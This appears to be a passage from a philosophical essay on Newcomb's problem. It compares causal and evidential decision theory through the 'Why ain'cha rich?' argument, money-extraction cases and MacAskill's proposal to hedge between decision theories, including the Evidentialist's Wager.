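Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this reply. He thought Rachel envies only Irene's choice, because the million would have been there for anyone who was going to refuse the thousand, for whatever reason. His advice was to "just do the act you envy".

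We can test this by giving Rachel either Irene's act or Irene's account, but not both. With Irene's act and her own account, Rachel ends up with nothing. With her own act and Irene's account, she ends up with $1,001,000, more than Irene has. So if "choice" is read narrowly, as what Rachel does once the psychologist has finished, she does not envy Irene's choice. Yudkowsky must have in mind something broader, which includes having been a person who would choose that way when the psychologist made his forecast. Rachel does envy that, but it is no longer open to her. Two-boxers therefore satisfy the envy principle on the narrow reading, where it is plausible, and violate it only on the broad reading, where a causal theorist has no reason to accept it.

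### Two ways to compare a thousand players

The premise that a rational method should not do worse than its rivals depends on which people we compare. Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes, half take one box and half take both, and the Predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get $0 | $990,000 |
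| 500 two-boxers | 5 people get $1,001,000 | 495 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among everyone who faces the problem, one-boxers get $979,000 more on average than two-boxers. But two-boxers get $1,000 more when the comparison is limited to people who face a full box, or to people who face an empty one. Each side therefore comes out ahead on the comparison it relies on. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

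A finer comparison is not always fairer. Sorting students by their exam results would make those who had not studied look better off in both groups, which is misleading because studying changes who passes. Sorting people by whether they have the smoking gene avoids this problem, because smoking does not change anyone's genes. The causal theorist's rule of sorting people by whatever their act cannot influence gives the right answer in both examples. That rule requires sorting Newcomb's players by the contents of box B.

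Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, gives the rule a more exact form. Chloe suggests that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over the long run the chooser can expect to face. A two-boxer can expect a run of mostly empty boxes and a one-boxer a run of mostly full ones, but two-boxing averages $1,000 more over either run. Chloe comes to think that rational people are good at creating wealth from what they find in front of them, but need not be the wealthiest.

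### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison needs people with equal opportunities, and he distinguishes two kinds of opportunity in an essay that Jack Spencer reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person has a C-opportunity to get a prize if they get it by what they do, or would have had a real chance of getting it by acting otherwise. Most two-boxers have no C-opportunity to get a million. A person has an E-opportunity to get a prize if their confidence in getting it varies with what they currently intend to do. Everyone who faces a reliable but fallible Predictor has the same E-opportunities. If those are the opportunities to equalize, the fair comparison includes all 1,000 players, and the one-boxers win.

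Spencer objects that one can give people E-opportunities by deluding them. If poor people had no chance of becoming rich, someone could still give them an E-opportunity to become rich by persuading them that hard work would do it. This shows that E-opportunities are not what people usually mean by opportunities. The objection is less damaging in Newcomb's problem, because the players there are not deluded. The record supports their confidence that they will find a million if they one-box. Spencer also points out that someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 plainly has better opportunities than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, which seems harder to answer.

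Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to show that two-boxers had the opportunity after all. He borrows a thought experiment from the free will debate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who wants Jones to do something and will intervene if Jones shows signs of doing anything else. Jones does it unprompted, so Black never intervenes. Defenders of such examples typically say that Jones still had no opportunity to do otherwise.

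In Ahmed's version, Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or one marked M, which pays nothing. A certain brain pattern precedes every decision to press M. If a chip detects the pattern, Black resets the machine so that either button pays an extra million dollars. The payoffs match Newcomb's, with pressing M corresponding to one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. No one was stopping him from pressing M, and because Black was ready to step in, he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million and cannot plead that he lacked one.

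Anyone who thinks that Frankfurt's original Jones could have done otherwise can reject this, and Ahmed claims only that one cannot hold both views. The argument also needs a Black who never misses a person about to press M. With an ordinary Predictor, someone really could one-box and miss the million, as five people in the table above did. A causal theorist could also say that without the brain pattern Jones was never in a position to press M. Ahmed considers this objection, which makes it harder for a two-boxer to say that people facing an empty box are free to take only that box.

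Ahmed thinks people face the same choice if they have the same information, while Schwarz thinks they do only if everything relevant outside their control is the same. Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his criterion to someone who does not already share his view of rational choice, and he thinks Ahmed cannot justify his either. If so, the argument from riches cannot decide between the theories, because one already needs a theory to choose which people to compare.

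### Cases in which evidential agents end up poorer

Lewis had also reached a stalemate, by another route. He asked whether one-boxers could be persuaded that a Predictor can make irrational people rich. To persuade them, he would have needed a problem in which people who follow EDT foreseeably lose. So he imagined that the Predictor changes its policy and leaves the million only if it expects the agent to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. The agent knows about the change.

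There can be no problem in which agents know that the Predictor leaves a million only when it predicts a choice that EDT counts as irrational. If EDT counted one-boxing as irrational, one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million, which would make it rational under EDT. If EDT counted two-boxing as irrational, two-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million and would bring another $1,000, so it would be rational. If the two were tied, neither would be irrational and the Predictor would never leave a million, but then two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and there would be no tie. Lewis concluded that an evidential agent can lose out in this way only by surprise, whereas causal agents knew what to expect. He therefore called the dispute a standoff.

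His proof concerns a single choice for which the Predictor pre-rewards one option. Later writers looked for problems in other kinds of cases. In one by Frank Arntzenius, which Schwarz retells, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether its bet will win. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if told it will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told it will lose. It loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

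In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed would count only what the agent can foresee from the information it has when it bets, and an agent that knows it will win its bet can foresee doing better by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz thinks this amounts to judging decision rules by whether they conform to EDT.

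Wells offers a two-stage case. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay. A light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast was "pay". Otherwise a second coin sets the light. If an evidential agent sees the light on, paying is evidence of a certain gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free has an expected value of about $2,667. If it sees the light off, paying has an expected value of about −$3,667, while taking the box for free is evidence of a certain loss of $4,000. The agent knows it would pay in either case, so it gives up $2,000 in advance to avoid seeing the light. On average it loses $1,000 a month, while a causal agent, who looks at the light and takes the box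 for free, gains $1,000 a month.

The coin works the same way for everyone here, so Wells thinks that evidential agents cannot complain of worse opportunities. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has conflated four different problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. According to Weatherson, part of the objection is that the two agents start with different evidence, since each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson doubts that one-boxers can consistently object to this, because the agents' evidence also differs in Newcomb's own problem, where the evidential agent expects a full box and the causal agent an empty one.

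Weatherson's own game avoids that difficulty. A chooser sees how a fair coin lands and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A second player, who has not seen the coin but has forecast the chooser's plan almost perfectly, then guesses how it landed. The chooser receives:

| Coin and choice | Second player guesses heads | Second player guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
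| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

When the coin lands heads, every agent says Up. When it lands tails, an evidential agent reasons that if it says Down, the second player will have foreseen this and will correctly guess tails, for a payoff of 44. If it says Up, the second player will have foreseen that it always says Up, and so will learn nothing and guess at random, for an average payoff of 34. The agent therefore says Down. But this plan also reveals the coin when it lands heads, and the agent then gets only 40, so its overall average is 42.

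Causal theories differ about what to do on tails, because neither option dominates. Under the version Gallow defends, the agent says Up. The second player then always has to guess at random, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Everyone has the same information when the coin lands tails, so differences in belief cannot explain the result.

Weatherson argues that defenders of EDT cannot consistently treat a higher average as proof of rationality. He does not claim that this refutes EDT or supports Gallow's theory, which still earns less in Newcomb's problem. He leaves open whether theories that evaluate something other than the consequences of the present act could use the argument from higher averages. I think his example seriously weakens the premise that a rational method never foreseeably does worse than a rival. An evidential theorist will want to reply that the chooser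 did as well as possible once the coin had landed tails, which is very close to what Rachel says to Irene.

### Bets that lose on average

Even a two-boxer who accepts none of this can say that causal agents at least never choose to lose money. If the opaque box is empty, they still get what is in the other one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against this defence in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

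In the first of two scenarios, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to buy, and her forecasts are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), while refusing costs nothing.

A causal agent nevertheless buys. Let *l* be its credence that the seller predicted it would buy the left box, and *r* its credence that she predicted it would buy the right one. The left box contains money with probability 1 − *l* and the right box with probability 1 − *r*. Since *l* and *r* add up to at most 1, they cannot both exceed 1/2. The agent must therefore think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. The expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Yet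 the agent knows beforehand that as soon as it has paid, it will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The second scenario turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller, who has already made her forecast, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent cannot commit itself to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. It expects to buy one and, because it views that future choice as an outside observer would, expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers, as an evidential agent does.

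Lewis's reply does not help here, because nobody reserved anything for the irrational. Every buyer could have left with what they came with. Spencer makes a similar point in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews about a case where an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or either of two boxes, one of which contains $100. A reliable predictor puts the $100 in whichever box it expects the agent to leave, and tosses a coin if it expects the agent to take the envelope. An agent who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box will value each box at $50 and pass over the envelope. People who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing. Spencer notes that the agents here have equal C-opportunities as well as equal E-opportunities, so neither side can object that the comparison is unfair.

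One causal reply is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, but the seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. If the buyer is a computer program and the seller knows its code, she can predict it entirely. Tossing a coin would help a buyer that has one, but ordinary CDT never requires the toss, and a seller who sees it could empty both boxes.

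Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks the scenario depends on a poor version of CDT, in which the agent evaluates its options using its credences from before it began to deliberate. He thinks it should use its credences at the moment of choice. A buyer that leans towards the left box then comes to think that box is probably empty and starts to lean the other way, so it never settles. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that in that case not buying is better than buying, or that the norms of rationality may not determine what the buyer should do.

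Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, is less troubled by regret. Discussing related cases by Andy Egan, he holds that an agent can rationally choose what it knows it will regret, as long as it maximizes causal expected utility given beliefs that reflect all its evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. This explains why the regret is not a contradiction, but it does little to make a foreseeable loss to a stranger look sensible when the agent would lose nothing by refusing.

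Another reply changes the theory while keeping two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a cautious agent that considers a range of credences, including some under which the left box is probably empty and some under which the right one is, and judges each option by the credences least favourable to it. This agent buys neither box, but it still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 under all of the credences it considers.

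In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better than one-boxing whatever the Predictor did, while buying a box from the seller is better than refusing only if the box is full. One can therefore think that buying is a mistake and still two-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first scenario a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. They may be right about the orthodox formula, but the scenario does not refute the dominance argument for two-boxing.

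A case by Gallow that Schwarz discusses comes closer to doing so. The agent takes one of three boxes, arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a $100 debt in the one before. If the predictor foresaw the agent's first choice, swapping leaves the agent $40 better off, whether or not the predictor foresaw the swap. A causal agent swaps and, if the predictor is infallible, loses $60 for certain. An evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor has put a debt in the causal agent's first box and nothing in the evidential agent's, so the setup favours evidential agents much as Newcomb's does. This reply is consistent with what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem, and it won't persuade anyone who found it unconvincing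 there.

### When the loss is a catastrophe

If the prize is the survival of a planet, the gap between the averages is measured in lives. In the asteroid case, about 495 of 500 one-boxing planets would survive, compared with about 55 of 500 two-boxing ones. Given those figures, it is hard to feel that the two-boxers did well. But a causal theorist can sort planets, like players, by the contents of box B, and point out that about 50 of the two-boxing planets survived only because they took the weak deflector. Neither side's argument about which comparison is fair depends on the size of the prize.

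Catastrophic stakes weaken the argument in one respect. Gallow's Erica defends her averages on the grounds that over many rounds a player's actual winnings almost certainly come close to the expected ones, but a species facing extinction has no second round. One-boxers can still say that their species has the better chance of surviving, but that claim relies on the evidential probabilities, and the original question is whether to act on them.

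Weatherson's game gives another reason not to be impressed by the size of the gap. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with x, the evidential agent still averages 42 and the causal agent averages (108 + x)/4, so the evidential agent does better if x is below 60 and worse if x is above 60. If x is a million, the averages are 42 and 250,027. But x can be won only if the coin lands heads, and in that case both agents say Up, so x does not affect the choice on which they disagree. Raising the stakes can therefore make either theory's followers look disastrously unsuccessful without giving them any new reason to choose differently.

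Intuitions about vivid suffering are also a poor guide to the dispute. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about two professors. Professor Causey keeps putting a finger into special electrical outlets and getting shocked, while people who leave the outlets alone do not. Each outlet has already scanned the brains of those nearby and chosen a program, and whichever program it chose, touching it is better than not touching it. Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good, because a device probably gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia would not fire. When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, Evidentia covers her ears. Both professors seem absurd, but Elga maintains that they face the same problem presented differently, so anyone who condemns one should side with the other. He conjectures that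 our intuitions respond to the presentation.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Newcomb's problem is so unlikely to arise that a causal agent can expect to lose almost nothing by being ready to two-box in it. The losing bets differ because a seller profits from every causal agent who buys, and so has an incentive to create the situation. Suppose each dollar is replaced by a million doses of a scarce vaccine. The causal buyer gives up a million doses for a box that it values at 1.5 million or more, and loses 250,000 doses on average. Or it hands over 200,000 doses the day before to avoid the offer. The reasoning is no worse than it was with dollars, but someone might build a brain scanner to gain 250,000 doses, which hardly anyone would do to earn a quarter.

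## Hedging between decision theories when the stakes are unequal

A person may reasonably be unsure which theory to trust. One policy is to act on whichever theory seems more probable. Someone with 51% credence in CDT would then take both boxes, however bad that choice would be if EDT is right. Another policy is to hedge, weighing each theory by both its probability and how much is at stake according to it. A theory that seems improbable can then decide the choice if a mistake would be far worse on that theory than on its rival.

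Nozick made a proposal of this kind in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He would multiply an act's causal and evidential expected utilities by weights and choose the act with the largest total. The philosopher William MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, develops a similar idea in which the weights are the agent's credences in the theories. If e is the credence in EDT and 1 − e the credence in CDT, the value of an act A is

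e × (evidential expected utility of A) + (1 − e) × (causal expected utility of A)

In a passage quoted in MacAskill's thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), Nozick called his weights "measures of the legitimate force of each principle". Nozick thought that neither principle was adequate alone, so even a perfectly informed person would go on weighing both. On MacAskill's view, the agent weighs them because it does not know which is right, so a proof of CDT would reduce e, its credence in EDT, to zero, and it would stop hedging.

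### A stick of gum and a million lives

The thesis supports hedging with two cases. In both, the Predictor is never wrong and fills box B only if it forecast one-boxing. In the first, box A holds a stick of gum, and box B, if full, holds the means to save a million lives. In the second, box A holds the means to save a million lives, and box B, if full, holds the means to save another million and a stick of gum.

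| | Box A | Box B, if full | At stake for EDT | At stake for CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gum in box A | Gum | 1,000,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives, less the gum | Gum |
| Lives in box A | 1,000,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives and gum | Gum | 1,000,000 lives |

MacAskill finds it clear that one should take one box when box A holds gum and two when it holds a million lives. EDT favours one box in each case and CDT favours two, so neither theory alone gives both of MacAskill's answers. An agent that hedges between the theories gives both for almost any credences in them.

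The case with lives in box A depends heavily on the Predictor's perfection. Let g be the value of the gum, measured in lives. Putting these prizes into the evidential threshold, 1/2 + T/(2M), gives

p > 1 − g/(2(1,000,000 + g))

If the gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT favours one-boxing only if the Predictor errs less than once in two trillion forecasts. With a 99% accurate Predictor, the evidential value is about 990,000 lives for one-boxing and 1,010,000 for two-boxing, so CDT and EDT both favour two-boxing. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) repeat the case in *The Evidentialist's Wager* without specifying the Predictor's accuracy. They say that EDT favours one-boxing in this case, which is true only if the Predictor is almost infallible.

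A reader who would take both boxes here may therefore be following EDT rather than hedging, but finding it hard to believe in a Predictor that never errs. MacAskill anticipates this objection and replies that his reactions would be the same if ten thousand children's lives replaced the gum. EDT would then favour one-boxing at any accuracy above about 99.5%, which is much easier to imagine. With a perfect Predictor, ten thousand lives would be at stake according to EDT and a million according to CDT, so a hedging agent would take both boxes unless its credence in EDT exceeded 99%. This reply has some force, but only for readers whose reaction stays the same when they really suppose that the Predictor is that good.

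MacAskill also uses the two cases against Nozick by supposing that someone faces both at once. CDT tells this person to take all four boxes, and EDT only the two opaque ones. Someone who hedges leaves the gum and takes the visible million lives, a combination that neither theory recommends. MacAskill thinks this person knowingly departs from what the correct theory requires, because the mixed choice is the only safe one for someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. For Nozick, the correct theory requires the mixed choice. MacAskill adds that Nozick never explains where the weights come from or why one should add the weighted values. These are fair complaints about the explanation, but both views recommend the same choice when the weights are the same.

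### How much credence in EDT is enough

One-boxing wins when EDT's stakes, multiplied by e, exceed CDT's stakes multiplied by 1 − e. If the prizes add up, EDT has (2p − 1)M − T at stake and CDT has T. The condition is then

e × ((2p − 1)M − T) > (1 − e) × T

which simplifies to

e > T/((2p − 1)M)

MacAskill and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a case they call Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. At p = 0.99, the evidential value of one-boxing is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives.

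| | At stake for EDT | At stake for CDT | Credence in EDT above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prizes | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Asteroid, if the agent expects to two-box | 0.881 of the Earth | 0.099 of the Earth | 10.1% |
| Moral Newcomb | 8.8 lives | 1 life | 10.2% |

These thresholds are easy to meet. An agent that took its credences from the split among decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey would have about 22% credence in one-boxing theories and would take one box in all three cases. That sample is very small, but an agent would need considerable confidence in CDT to have less than 10% credence in one-boxing theories, and extraordinary confidence to have less than 0.1%.

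A larger catastrophe does not lower the thresholds, because only the ratio of the theories' stakes matters. An agent with 5% credence in EDT takes one box when a million dollars is at stake, but takes both when the Earth is at stake if it expects to two-box.

In the asteroid case, the threshold also depends on what the agent expects to do. If it expects to take one box, only 0.001 is at stake according to CDT, and the threshold credence in EDT falls to about 0.1%. At 5% credence, whichever choice the agent expects to make is the better hedge, so it can settle on either one, and its credences alone don't determine which.

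### Whether intuitions follow the stakes

If people hedge without realizing it, their choices should depend on the ratio of the prizes. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* asserts that almost everyone would switch from one box to two at some point if the amount in box A were raised from one cent to $100,000,000. The formula above converts a switching point into a credence. With a million dollars in box B and a 99% accurate Predictor, a committed evidential agent switches at $980,000, and a hedging agent that switches at $49,000 has 5% credence in EDT.

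MacAskill tried something similar on himself. He once considered himself a committed one-boxer, but he felt almost no inclination to take one box when box A held $10 and box B might hold $20. Those amounts give the two theories equal stakes if the Predictor is perfect. He began to feel inclined to take one box only when box B might hold about twenty times as much as box A. On the hedging account, that also implies a credence in EDT of about 5%.

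MacAskill thinks the same mechanism explains why different cases seem to refute different theories. In the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where most people think one may smoke, he guesses that EDT has about ten times as much at stake as CDT. He then raises EDT's stakes by supposing that the condition that makes people smoke also makes them burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday and die in agony. Susan has never wanted to smoke, but the day before that birthday she has a slight whim to try a cigarette. CDT says she should, because smoking would still cause no harm, but MacAskill finds it very clear that she should not.

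In a case by Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost certain that he is not one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press it. On CDT, as usually applied, he should press, but most people think he should not. MacAskill judges that EDT has more than 99 times as much at stake as CDT in this case, and about 99 times as much in Newcomb's problem, so hedging favours the evidential answer. If someone who hedges would smoke when EDT has ten times as much at stake, but take one box when it has 99 times as much, their credence in EDT must be between 1% and about 9%. MacAskill's own switching point falls within that range. But he estimated the ratios by consulting his reactions to the cases, so the ratios' agreement with those reactions is only weak support for hedging.

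MacAskill and colleagues report that, in a study they ran with other coauthors, people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT than according to CDT. They give no sample size or percentages, so their report doesn't show how strong the effect was.

Such a result would also have other explanations. People who follow EDT and doubt the Predictor's accuracy become more willing to one-box as box B becomes more valuable. So do people who suspect that their choice affects what is in the box, even if they give EDT no credence. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal. To find out whether people hedge, a study would have to vary the ratio while checking what participants believed about the Predictor's accuracy and their own influence on the box.

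### The same idea as an argument for CDT

MacAskill concluded in 2016 that accounting for uncertainty about decision theory gives strong new reasons to prefer the causal approach. The thesis gives two. The simpler one is that wanting to take one box for a million dollars is poor evidence for EDT. If the stakes are 99 times higher for EDT than for causal decision theory, a person needs only slightly more than 1% credence in EDT to want one box. A fair test would make the stakes equal for both theories, and in that case MacAskill's intuition favours taking two boxes.

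The other reason concerns the complaint that causal agents end up poorer. Hedging has a causal version, which uses the agent's present credences in the theories, and an evidential version, which uses its credences given the act. The two differ only if the agent's choice is evidence about which theory is right. Suppose box A can save one million lives and box B, if full, two million. Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and is almost certain that box B is full, but would be almost certain that it was empty if she took both boxes. She also thinks that she is typical, and that what typical people do in such cases is good evidence about which theory is right. One-boxing would raise her credence in EDT to 52%, and two-boxing would lower it to 40%.

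In millions of lives, both theories value one-boxing at 2, while EDT values two-boxing at 1 and CDT values it at 3. The two ways of hedging give:

- Causal: one-boxing 2, two-boxing 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98
- Evidential: one-boxing 2, two-boxing 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

Under the evidential version, Sophie therefore takes both boxes and foreseeably saves about a million lives, when she could have expected to save two million. MacAskill infers that the right way to hedge is probably causal. He thinks it would be odd to combine causal hedging with an evidential theory of ordinary choice, so he also counts the example as some evidence for CDT.

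This example need not trouble a convinced evidential theorist much. With full credence in EDT, Sophie would take one box and save the two million. She loses lives because she gives CDT substantial weight and lets her own choice increase that weight. The example still counts against the general principle that a rational procedure never foreseeably does worse than a rival, which Weatherson's coin game had already put in doubt.

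### Theories about theories

Apart from intuitions about the stakes, MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments for taking into account uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. One uses cases in which only one of the theories ranks the options equally. If box A is empty and box B may hold a million dollars, CDT ranks the options equally, while EDT favours taking one box by $980,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. If box A instead holds $980,000, EDT ranks them equally and CDT favours taking both boxes by that amount. An agent with some credence in each theory seems to have a good reason to take one box in the first case and both in the second. An agent bound to follow the correct theory, whichever it is, would have such a reason in only one of the cases.

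The other argument supposes that a book arrives from the year 10,000 and reveals which decision theory is correct, with proofs that would convince anyone. An agent facing Moral Newcomb may read it for $5. On EDT, it is better to one-box at once than to pay first, and the same is true of two-boxing on CDT. If the agent ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, it should not buy the book, but refusing seems reckless with lives at stake. On the hedging account, the book is well worth $5, because an agent with 5% credence in EDT would otherwise take both boxes, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44 lives.

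The argument from ties could support a weaker rule, under which the agent follows its preferred theory and uses the other only to break ties. MacAskill and colleagues accept that these two arguments show only that uncertainty about theories matters in some way, but they think anyone who grants this should plausibly accept hedging too.

Hedging also leads to a regress. An agent that doubts its decision theory should presumably doubt its way of hedging as well. It might have some credence in My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on whichever theory one finds most probable. To weigh that rule against hedging, the agent needs a third-order theory, but it can be uncertain about that theory too, and so on without end.

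In his thesis, MacAskill answers that the objection would rule out decision theory altogether. Every decision theory takes some of an agent's uncertainty into account, and the only non-arbitrary stopping place would be to take none into account. He also thinks the regress usually does no harm, because an agent can stop once all the higher theories it takes seriously recommend the same act. For instance, the causal and evidential versions of hedging almost always agree.

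This second answer does not deal with My Favourite Theory. If an agent thinks CDT more probable but EDT has much more at stake, My Favourite Theory recommends taking two boxes and hedging recommends taking one, and those are exactly the situations in which hedging matters. MacAskill also constructs a case in which the recommendation never settles. An agent has 18/23 credence in a risk-neutral way of weighing theories and 5/23 in a risk-averse way, with the same credences at every higher level. Option X is better by 1 on the risk-neutral view, and option Y is better by 4 on the risk-averse one. The risk-neutral calculation favours Y, by 20/23 to 18/23. The risk-averse calculation takes the square roots of the stakes and favours X, by 18/23 to 10/23. The second margin is four times the first, so the next level has the same relative stakes with X and Y exchanged, and the recommendation alternates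 forever. MacAskill accepts that there may be no fact about what is most rational in such a case.

MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it can be solved. They also leave open what kind of "ought" could apply to hedging, since the correct decision theory already determines what it is rational to do. They therefore argue only that if people ought to hedge, altruists should generally follow EDT.

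### The Evidentialist's Wager

The argument adds other people to the problem. The universe is probably very large, and many humans or aliens who reason much as the agent does may face similar choices elsewhere or at other times. An agent that takes one box gains evidence that these correlated agents also take one box and find it full. An altruist also cares about the people those agents would save. These extra lives raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because the agent's choice does not influence anyone else's.

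Suppose n other agents each face Moral Newcomb, and the agent's credence that any one of them one-boxes is higher by d if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes. EDT then has 8.8 × (1 + dn) lives at stake and CDT still has one. One-boxing wins when

e > 1/(1 + 8.8 × (1 + dn))

MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with only 1% credence in EDT, who would take one box only if EDT's stakes increased by a factor of 11.25. Even if the agent's choice is very weakly correlated with other agents' choices (d = 0.01), 1,025 other agents are enough to produce that increase.

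| Other agents, with d = 0.01 | Lives at stake for EDT | Credence in EDT above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 17.6 | 5.4% |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 88,000 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 88 million | 1 in 88 million |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If one in a billion of those people faced a problem like this, there would be ten million such agents. In the asteroid case, adding a thousand other planets in the same position, with d = 0.01, likewise lowers the required credence from 10% to about 1%. The wager also applies to an agent that divides its credence between CDT and functional decision theory (FDT), because FDT is also sensitive to some of these correlations. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its algorithm wherever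 that algorithm runs.

These figures fit with MacAskill's earlier case for CDT. Someone persuaded by it might keep only 5% credence in EDT, but under the wager that person would still take one box in Moral Newcomb if there were about 116 other agents. A person can consistently think that CDT is probably correct and act on EDT anyway.

The estimates of n are the weakest part of the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure counts people, and nobody knows how many of them will meet a reliable Predictor with boxes of medicine. MacAskill and colleagues call this a thorny empirical matter, though they consider their own numbers conservative. One point in their favor is that an agent who faces such a Predictor learns that these situations occur, and so should raise its estimate of how many others face them.

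### A common scale, and an evil twin

All of these sums assume that a life at stake counts the same under EDT as under CDT. Such assumptions are controversial for moral theories, since it is hard to compare the weight of a duty not to kill with a quantity of happiness. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they disagree only about which probabilities to use. An altruist who is certain how much each outcome matters can use the same values in both calculations. If the values have to come from the agent's preferences, MacAskill and colleagues appeal to a theorem by Joyce that covers both theories. The theories agree when the agent supposes something trivially true, so the agent's preferences on that supposition can fix one scale for both.

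A critic may object, by analogy with total and average utilitarianism, that this choice of scale unfairly determines the result. Total utilitarianism evaluates outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we stipulate that the two views have equal stakes in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of well-being is a billion times as valuable on the total view as on the average view. Anyone who hedged between them would nearly always follow the total view, and many people reject the stipulation for this reason. Giving EDT and CDT equal stakes where there are no correlations might be a similar mistake.

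MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which the common scale favours CDT. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds either $20,000 for it or nothing. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts and always makes the same choice, but gives the money to an organization that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. At p = 0.99 and without the twin, one-boxing is better by $9,600 according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by $10,000 according to CDT. Adding the twin halves EDT's figure to $4,800 and leaves CDT's unchanged, so the credence in EDT needed for one-boxing rises from 51% to about 68%.

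So the scale does not guarantee that EDT has more at stake, whereas the utilitarian stipulation guarantees that the average view never has more at stake. But MacAskill and colleagues also hold that cases like the evil twin's are rare, and that large numbers of correlated agents will usually make EDT's stakes much larger than CDT's. The critic can accept the scale and still object that EDT nearly always wins in practice.

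If there were many evil twins rather than one, and they outnumbered the agents who share the altruist's aims, one-boxing would be evidence of a great deal of harm, and EDT would strongly favour two-boxing. The same would happen if most of the relevant agents were anti-correlated, tending to take two boxes when the agent takes one. Under the wager, the agent would still follow EDT, but EDT would no longer recommend one-boxing.

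MacAskill and colleagues think ordinary induction supports the belief that more agents resemble oneself than do the opposite. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, so EDT should have high stakes in one direction or the other. This conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent's expected utility depends on its credences about the balance. If the agent thinks an excess of correlated agents is exactly as likely as an equally large excess of anti-correlated ones, the possibilities cancel and EDT's stakes remain at 8.8 lives, even if one group is in fact larger.

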